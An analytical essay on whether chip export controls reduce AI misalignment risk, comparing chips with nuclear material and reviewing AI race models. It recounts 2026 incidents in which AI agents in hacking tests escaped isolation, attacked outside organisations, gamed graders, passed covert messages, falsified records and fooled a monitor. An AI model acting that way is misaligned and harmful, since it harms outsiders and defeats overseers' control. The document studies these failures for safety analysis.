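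Non-proliferation does reduce the risk of nuclear accidents, because fewer nuclear-armed states means fewer arsenals in which something can go wrong. Suppose each nuclear-armed state had a one in a thousand chance every year of causing a catastrophe by accident. The yearly risk would be about 3 percent with thirty such states and about 0.9 percent with nine. But limiting the number of states would not make those nine any less accident-prone, and they would have to change how they handled their weapons to get the risk well below 0.9 percent.

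The same arithmetic applies to AI if each developer adds its own risk of losing control. If the leaders reach dangerous capabilities years before anyone else, most of the risk in those years comes from them, and keeping chips from newcomers does not reduce it.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Klyman and Piliero think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities, but they accept the main argument for the comparison, that both technologies need finite physical inputs, which governments can count.

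In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare how enriched uranium and AI models are produced. Uranium ore is mined, processed and then enriched to a low or high level. In AI, raw materials are made into chips, which developers use to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and inspectors might be able to monitor both.

The appendix also notes that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. A centrifuge processes uranium and a chip processes data, so a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. This comparison largely answers the objection that chips are harmless in themselves, because centrifuges are too. Governments control centrifuges because enrichment capacity largely determines a country's breakout time, the minimum time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb.

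Chips look easier to control than nuclear goods in one respect, since some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer. Each dual-use good on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists, which exporting countries use to restrict nuclear trade, has between 6 and 59. Sastry and colleagues suggest that governments could also track chips by adapting the unique identifiers and tamper-proofing they use for uranium.

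Other differences make chips harder to control. They aren't radioactive, so border guards can't find them with radiation detectors, and inspectors can't rely on radiation measurements as they do for uranium and plutonium. Trained models can also spread without any chips crossing a border. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who gets them can skip the training, which takes an enormous amount of compute, and run the model with much less. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because a country that steals a bomb design still has to obtain the plutonium.

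Chips also have many more legitimate uses than weapons-usable nuclear material. Klyman and Piliero say nuclear programmes have hard lines between peaceful and military work, since a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel. They go too far in saying that those two processes have no peaceful purpose. The International Panel on Fissile Materials lists highly enriched uranium set aside for research reactors, and says India uses separated plutonium to fuel its first breeder reactor. But these uses are few and specialised. An AI model that helps a chemist find a new drug might also help someone make a nerve agent, and no inspector could tell those uses apart by looking at the chips.

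AI has no clear counterpart to 8 kg of plutonium either. AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons have a binary strategic value, because even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more useful gradually as it improves. Regulators can still choose a threshold. Sastry and colleagues mention 10²⁶ operations of training compute as an example, but warn that such numbers go out of date quickly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a rate towards the low end of the estimates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years. By contrast, the IAEA still uses significant quantities for uranium that date from 1980.

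Most of these differences bear on proliferation and matter much less for misalignment at a leading developer.

### A warhead has no aims

The most important difference for misalignment is that a warhead has no goals. It can go off by accident, and people can steal it or fire it by mistake, but it will not try to bypass its own lock. Designers also understand the physics well enough to predict how a warhead should behave in a fire or a fall. They can usually trace a failure to a component, as an engineer did after the Goldsboro accident.

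Nobody can predict how an AI system will behave from the chips that trained it. Two developers could use the same number of chips for the same number of months and produce systems with quite different tendencies, because they chose different data and rewarded different behaviour. An inspector who counted the chips would learn something about how capable the systems might be, but not whether they would do as their developers intended. An inspector who counts plutonium learns much more about the danger, because the amount sets a rough upper limit on how many bombs a state could build.

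Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who said that the United States needs to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology it would want its competitors to use as well. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. A similar lock for AI would be useful against theft, but misalignment can cause harm after an authorised person has entered the code. A capable AI system might also find a way past the lock, which the designers of nuclear weapons never had to worry about.

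Nuclear risk is not fully understood. Warheads are predictable, but the organisations and warning systems around them are much less so. In 1983, for example, Soviet satellites gave a false alarm of a missile attack. Like AI, nuclear command is a complicated system that can fail in ways its designers did not foresee, but with AI the model at the centre of the system is unpredictable too.

The objection to relying on chip control is stronger than the equivalent objection to relying on control of nuclear material. A state that held nuclear material legally could reduce the remaining risk with better switches on its weapons, stricter procedures and smaller arsenals, and its engineers broadly knew how to build the switches. A leading AI developer needs equivalents of all these and also a way to find out what its system will do, which chip control can't provide. A limit on compute could still keep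 the developer from training a system more capable than it can control, much as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have kept every country from doing dangerous nuclear work itself.

### What researchers do with the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history or policy for lessons about AI. She sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ a lot. Researchers can take from it a vocabulary for thinking about deterrence and stability, as well as warnings about approaches that failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once made similar ones about nuclear technology.

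She excluded from her review any work that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations about AI. She was therefore less likely to include writers who think the comparison is worthless. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but this selection makes it weak evidence that policies borrowed from that history would work.

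According to a work that Hatz discusses, the failure of the Baruch Plan shows that rivals will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. The same work argues that the non-proliferation treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb spreading further. Washington and Beijing don't yet have a comparable shared view of AI. If China sees chip controls as a way to keep America ahead, it has little reason to help maintain them and strong reason to build its own chips.

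The works on domestic regulation deal with a problem much closer to misalignment at a leading developer. They mostly cover how governments regulate nuclear power stations and other risky industries, such as aviation. A company that runs a reactor obtains its fuel legally but must still satisfy a regulator that the reactor is safe. One proposal in the review would apply this principle, called affirmative safety, to AI by requiring developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below preset limits. Hatz finds this group of works quite optimistic that AI regulators can build on proven methods. But a nuclear regulator can check an operator's case against well-understood physics, while several of the same works describe AI systems as black boxes, so even a developer willing to make the case for its system's safety might not know how.

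## How catastrophe could begin inside a well-supplied developer

For misalignment at a leading developer to end in catastrophe, several things would have to go wrong in turn:

1. Training rewards behaviour that differs from what the developer meant.
2. Tests fail to reveal it.
3. The developer uses the model internally before releasing it.
4. Staff give the model tools and research work.
5. The model acts outside its authority.
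6. A more capable model does the same, and people cannot regain control or repair the damage.

Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 illustrate every step on this list except the last. No export rule limited either company's chips, and a rule on who else may buy chips would not have prevented any of the steps.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. It ran the models as agents, which take actions on a computer over many steps without a person directing them. It also removed some of the safeguards used in its public products, to see the models' full capabilities. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around both restrictions,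 broke into Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, did the rest.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could redact their report, and they did not try to confirm OpenAI's account.

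The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed.

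The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several fake people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

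| Incident | Developer of the models | Setting | Harm found | Did a chip control restrict the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Internal hacking test; agents broke out of their isolation | Agents ran code on 41 production systems, took credentials and copied four private code repositories | No |
| Three breaches disclosed on 30 July | Anthropic | Hacking tests with an internet connection left open by mistake | Agents reached several hundred rows of one company's data, released malicious software that ran on 15 systems, and broke into another company's application | No |
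| January breach disclosed in September | Anthropic | Hacking test with the same kind of mistake | An agent gained administrator access and saw a person's private information | No |
| AISI's 19 actions, July | Anthropic (17) and OpenAI (2) | Government hacking test with internet access allowed on purpose | AISI found no real-world harm | No |

These incidents had different causes. OpenAI's agents got past barriers, while the models in the other tests had an open connection. Only OpenAI's agents attacked as a large group, although one agent in AISI's test left instructions that later agents used. But in every case, a model from a favoured developer acted against outsiders without anyone's permission.

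### What training rewarded

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its training records. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw in the set-up to copy the original and submitted the copy, and the training process rewarded it. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site's interface didn't allow this. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time from there.

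OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised probing of computer systems became more common during training that contributed to the internal model. Agents also learned to pass messages through channels not meant for communication. The overall rate of this behaviour stayed fairly steady, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents working on other tasks, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the behaviour spread from legitimate training in which agents benefit from working together.

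This is good evidence that training contributed to the July attack, though OpenAI searched for these patterns after it knew what had happened and says only that the rewards may have played a part. Anthropic's case is less clear, because the company looked for a training cause for Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single one. The same kind of faulty reasoning appeared in training records but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that training was not directly rewarding it.

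A chip rule affects how much training a developer can do, but not whether an automatic grader gives full marks to a copied answer. A small developer could make that mistake too, but a large one may find it harder to avoid. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task has a legitimate solution. A generous supply of chips therefore probably makes this problem slightly worse.

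### Why testing missed it

Anthropic audits its models before release but says the audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real.

Rare behaviour is hard to catch in a test. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk, a test of a thousand runs would have about a 4 percent chance of including a bad one. But the risk depended heavily on the situation. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, and in AISI's test about one run in twelve went wrong. A few dozen runs may be enough to catch the behaviour if the tester thinks of the right situation to test.

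Models sometimes behave better when they detect a test. Mythos 5 did roughly the reverse, attacking real systems while insisting in its written reasoning that they were simulated. When Anthropic later tested a new automated monitor on the record of that attack, the monitor missed the attack because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to more of this activity, and they advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked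 the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The agents had a new message board by 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

The people who saw these signs did not grasp what they meant, or did not tell the people who might have.

### Use inside the company

An unreleased model can still be dangerous if its developer uses it internally. OpenAI never released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and one of the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July also involved an internal research model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment is more likely to cause catastrophic harm through Anthropic's own use of its models than through customers' use.

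Customers also get a more heavily guarded product. When OpenAI recreated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to break into computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is reassuring about ChatGPT, but developers deliberately remove such protections when measuring what a new model can do.

In October, Anthropic described another internal danger in a filing for its planned stock market listing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company said its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do research, including safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that research or introduce weaknesses into the training of later models, and Anthropic's monitoring does not cover every use. Companies list many risks in such filings,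 partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this shows only that Anthropic considers the danger possible.

The agents in the July attack had access to tools and recognised that they were exceeding their authority. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were active on the message board as the attack gathered pace. More than 90 percent quickly joined, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because the next step seemed unauthorised, then carried on when another agent posted a message telling it to go. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

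Most of these agents were trying to pass a test that they could not pass honestly. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the work, but they expected the automatic scorer to check their methods. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents reached their answers.

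Neither account finds evidence of settled hostile aims. When agents tried to falsify records of their actions, they were trying to fool the scorer, and OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agents' aims did drift, though, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. AI systems can do serious damage without hostile aims. In this case, hundreds of agents targeted an uninvolved company because they were trying to pass an exam.

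Chip controls could not have kept computing power from these agents, because the agents already ran on OpenAI's chips. They also pooled the computing power of runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate.

### Milder readings and the developers' own ratings

Some observers find this much less alarming. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had let the agents use the internet freely. But since it had, and had also switched off the filters against hacking, he was not at all surprised that they attacked real targets. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage.

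There are good reasons for the milder reading. All of these incidents happened in hacking tests, where attacking a computer system is the assignment. Anthropic's tests had a faulty connection, AISI sometimes misconfigured its instructions so that the task seemed to have no permitted solution, and OpenAI unintentionally gave many of its agents impossible tasks. Better-designed tests would probably have prevented most of the harm, which was small.

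But bad test design does not explain everything. AISI says that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, arguing that the models had believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after running experiments on the records.

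In one set of experiments, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack and edited what the model saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing and a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It still says the models pursued nothing beyond their assigned tasks and did not try to evade oversight.

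The question of volition matters less than the Breakthrough writers suggest, because a system can be misaligned without having anything resembling a will.

In its August report, Anthropic rates the expected harm from known misalignment as low and judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it has not noticed. It also lists reasons it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

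Outsiders have checked these ratings only in part. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it redacted nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on much more internal data. METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

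The milder reading is probably right about how dangerous the 2026 systems were. It is less reassuring about systems that are better at hacking and have the same faults. The following year's models could pose a much higher risk even if the July models deserve a low risk rating.

### From a breach to a catastrophe

OpenAI recovered from the July attack. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the internal model's family and locked away the models' weights, and both OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their riskier work. But OpenAI first noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. A more capable system might use such a delay to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control, where nobody could simply switch it off. Anthropic says that none of its models tried this in the breaches it disclosed in July.

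Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that the Hugging Face attack did minimal economic damage, but argues that a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That disaster would still fall well short of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, but he expects the potential damage to keep growing after that if models become more powerful without adequate safeguards.

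His argument assumes that capabilities will rise faster than alignment improves. The evidence on alignment is mixed. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time, which is a large improvement but still a terrible rate. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which in this case was true, so the experiment doesn't settle what they would do to real systems. Anthropic also warns that monitoring gets harder as models advance.

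In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack, writing in a personal capacity, calls it a major warning shot that might be the last. That may be too gloomy, since several more incidents came to light within weeks. But a system better at avoiding detection would give people less warning.

The damage could also build up gradually, without a break-in. A model that does safety research might report that a flawed method works, or leave a weakness in the code that trains the next model. If people relied on its work, the next model could be harder to control, and they might not find out why until that model was widely used.

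### AI systems that build their successors

That danger grows with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model might write code, run experiments and suggest better training methods, helping the developer build a stronger model sooner. The stronger model can then take over more of the research. Progress could speed up with each round, unless the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the models' ability to find them.

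The best outside evidence that this has begun comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic has not released the models that are speeding up the work the most.

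Other evidence in the report is weaker. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure comes from interviews and informal polls, and people often misjudge how much a tool helps them. If everyone had become 12 times as productive, progress would probably have more than doubled, unless something else was holding it back. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

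Anthropic estimated in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that describes the model and its risks, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.5 or more. The estimate surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

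Human researchers remain in control of the process, according to METR. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He also says that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks grow.

Suppose a safety team needs six months to develop a reliable test for some dangerous behaviour. At 1.9 times the old pace, models would advance in that time by as much as they used to in more than eleven months, and the test might be out of date by the time it was ready. AI could speed up the safety team too, but the team would then depend on work by the same kind of system it was trying to check.

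### What plentiful compute adds

A developer with more chips can run more agents at once, which makes at least one incident more likely even if the risk per run is small. Anthropic's first search found a rate of one bad run in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35 percent chance of producing at least one incident, and 100,000 runs about a 99 percent chance. These figures assume that every run is equally risky and independent of the others, which is too simple. In the Hugging Face attack, a discovery by one agent quickly became available to hundreds. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time.

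More compute also lets each agent work for longer. OpenAI gave some of its agents far more time to reason than its public products allow, and found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. The AI systems that speed up research also need chips, so a well-supplied developer can run more of these systems. However, METR doesn't think that faster growth in training compute caused the recent acceleration.

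But safety work also needs compute. After its first search missed an incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which would have been impractical by hand. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning behind its incidents, and that training also requires chips. The outside investigators at OpenAI relied on generous access to AI models to analyse more than a thousand long records in a few days.

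A shortage of chips could therefore make a developer less safe, if it cut back on monitoring to keep training. A developer with plenty of chips can do both, but it still has to use some of them for monitoring. Before July, OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning on many of its training runs. But it was not running any such monitors on the tests in which the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

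## Whether fewer competitors make the leaders more careful

Chip control might still reduce misalignment risk indirectly. If fewer developers can build dangerous systems, the total risk is lower, though never below the leader's own. A leader with no close competitors may also take more care, but at present the leader's closest competitors are mostly other American companies.

### Adding up the risks

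Suppose several developers each build a dangerous system, and developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

where ∏ means that the terms for all the developers are multiplied together. The table applies this to a leader with four followers, each of which has a 10 percent risk.

| Leader's own risk | Total with four followers | Total with no followers |
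|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38% | 5% |
| 30% | 54% | 30% |

Removing the followers eliminates most of the total risk if the leader is careful, but less than half of it if the leader is reckless. In both cases, removing them cannot reduce the total below the leader's own risk.

Real developers use similar methods and could share the same flaw, so their risks are probably not independent. In the extreme case, the safer developers fail only when the riskiest one does, and the total risk equals the riskiest developer's risk. Removing the followers would then cut the total from 10 percent to 5 percent if the leader were careful, but would not reduce it if the leader's own risk were 30 percent.

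The total risk also depends on timing. If the leader builds its system first and nothing goes wrong, the followers may copy whatever made it safe. If that cut each follower's risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, the total risk for the careful leader and its followers would be about 12 percent instead of 38 percent. But followers may also copy an unnoticed fault, especially if they train on the leader's outputs.

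The formula also assumes that each developer could separately cause a catastrophe. If only the winner of the race can cause one, the total risk is the average of the developers' risks, weighted by their chances of winning. If the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning and each follower has a 10 percent chance, the total risk with a careful leader is 7 percent, and removing the followers cuts it to 5 percent. With a reckless leader, the total risk is 22 percent, and removing the followers raises it to 30 percent because they were safer than the leader.

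All these figures hold the leader's own risk fixed. The case for chip control is stronger if the leader becomes more careful once its rivals fall behind, and economists and philosophers have built several models of this effect.

### When safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

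A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The results depend on what the teams know. These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas give when μ is 2 and enmity is at its maximum:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
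|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A disaster is more likely here when there are more teams, which supports the hope that chip control will help. It is more surprising that a disaster also becomes more likely when teams know more about capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners.

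Contrary to the general rule, extra teams make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

The case in which everyone knows everything matters most for chip control, because it links the leader's safety to its lead. Let the leader be ahead of the second team by Δ and choose safety s. To overtake it, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ, and that is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). These are equal when

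s = Δ / e

so the leader can afford exactly this much safety without tempting the second team to overtake. A larger lead makes the leader safer, and so does a less hostile rival. However, the lead is a fixed fact in this model. It takes no account of how long a lead lasts or what a team does with it, and it assumes that a disaster can come only from the winner.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews later work, including a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They found that when an industry is split among more firms, a fixed pool of resources shifts towards speed.

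### When developers buy their lead

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The lead therefore depends on what the developers buy, and a policymaker can change it by changing the price each one pays.

They find that the risk of disaster can fall almost to zero if one developer gets compute so cheaply that its rivals practically can't compete, because that developer no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can spend heavily on safety. Smaller advantages can do harm. If extra performance makes safety little or no more expensive, helping the stronger developer forces the weaker one to cut corners on safety. If extra performance makes safety much more expensive, helping the stronger developer relieves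 the pressure on it and is safer than helping the weaker one. But when extra performance raises the cost of safety most steeply, the safest policy is to help neither.

So it matters whether the American advantage is large enough. American labs have about 16 times the compute of Chinese ones. In one of the paper's standard examples, performance grows with the square root of compute, so a sixteenfold advantage in compute gives a fourfold advantage in performance if both sides devote the same share of their compute to performance. The leader would win 80 percent of the time, which still leaves the rival enough of a chance to compete.

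There are other reasons not to apply the result directly to export controls. It concerns cheaper compute for one developer, whereas export controls make compute scarcer for the leader's competitors and barely change the leader's own supply. Jensen and colleagues add that their result would not strictly hold if developers valued performance for its own sake, and AI companies do, since better models earn more money. They also checked their claims by computer at many points rather than proving them.

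*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) helps show what a leader would do with no rival. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good, so neither has a lead until one stops. The risk of disaster depends only on the level of the more advanced firm. A monopolist keeps going as long as further progress raises its future profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster it adds. For example, it would accept a 1 percent chance of disaster for a month's progress that raised all its later profits by 2 percent.

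With two firms, the more advanced one always goes at least as far as the monopolist would, and rivalry can push it further. Removing the rival can therefore make the leader stop as early as the monopolist would, but no earlier. That stopping point may not be safe for everyone else, because the monopolist considers only its own profits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to prevent them.

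### Two countries and four outcomes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models a race between two countries, a frontrunner and a laggard. The preprint comes from researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute and other institutions. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and co-author Leonard Dung also co-wrote two of the papers against racing discussed earlier.

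Each country chooses once whether to race or pause. Racing improves its chance of winning but brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A country that pauses can still win, and does so safely. The choice depends on the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, how uncertain the technology is, and the harm from losing control, C. A safe victory is worth 1, so at C = 2 losing control is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

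Four kinds of race result:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** each would pause if it could be sure that the other would too.
- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

The preprint's formulas show how the capability gap affects each country. The table gives the value of C above which a country prefers to pause, assuming the winner takes everything and the technology is fairly predictable. The right-hand column is for a frontrunner with an 88 percent chance of winning when both countries make the same choice.

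| | Equal countries | Clear frontrunner |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner pauses if the laggard pauses | 1.6 | any C |
| Frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| Laggard pauses if the frontrunner pauses | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Laggard pauses even if the frontrunner races | 8.9 | 16.4 |

A wider gap makes the frontrunner much more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. Suppose both countries put C at 2. If they are equal, they are in the Trust world, where they might both pause, with no risk of catastrophe, or both race, with a 15 percent risk. If one is clearly ahead, they are in the Subversion world, where the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 38 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe is about 6 percent. On these assumptions, chip control helps if both countries would otherwise race, but does harm if they could have agreed to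 pause.

Aditya Sinha applied the preprint to chips in a September 2026 column for The New Indian Express. He describes the four worlds correctly but wrongly calls the 15 percent risk a survey median. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a reasonable estimate after looking at several surveys, and they note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent.

Sinha also says the model shows that Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when its chip supply falls. The preprint doesn't discuss export controls, so this is his own inference. The formulas partly support it, since widening the gap never leads a laggard to pause. But with a large enough gap, a racing laggard would win only about 3 percent of the time, and the risk of catastrophe would fall below half a percent.

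That reassuring figure depends on the frontrunner pausing. The model also gives a racing country the same 15 percent risk whatever its lead, so it can't represent a leader that continues development but takes more care, which is perhaps the most likely way for a lead to help. It treats each country as a single player too, which leaves out competition within the United States.

### The closest rivals also have chips

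Several American companies compete at the frontier, while Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, endorsed the idea within 48 hours, according to Sinha. Export controls leave all four companies free to buy chips. The controls may even help those that are behind catch up, because some of the chips China can't buy go to American firms.

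This changes the counting argument. Suppose two of the four followers in the earlier example are American and two are Chinese. Removing the two Chinese developers would cut the total risk from 38 percent to 23 percent, which is still more than four times the careful leader's 5 percent.

It matters even more for the pressure on the leader. In the formula s = Δ / e, Δ is the leader's lead over the second team. If an American company is second, pushing a third-place Chinese company further behind does not change how careful the leader is.

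Supporters of the controls can reasonably answer that a hostile rival can matter more than a close one. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their formula is easy to extend to teams with different levels. For example, an American follower that trailed by 0.1 and had an enmity of 0.2 towards the leader would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5. A Chinese follower that trailed by 0.4 and had an enmity of 1 would allow only 0.4, so it would set the limit despite being four times as far behind. Chip controls that widened the Chinese follower's gap to 0.5 would raise the leader's safety level from 0.4 to 0.5. Beyond that, the American follower would set the limit, and further denial would not make the leader any safer.

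Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. American companies seem to feel the pressure from each other. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the commercial side of the same problem, in which a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

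Sinha reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president to oppose a proposed industry self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs. If his account is right, companies with free access to chips blocked a safety measure because of their rivalry with one another, and China had little to do with it.

### When Anthropic promises to wait

Anthropic, a leading developer, takes the size of its lead into account in its safety rules. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, drops the previous version's commitment to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic explains that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

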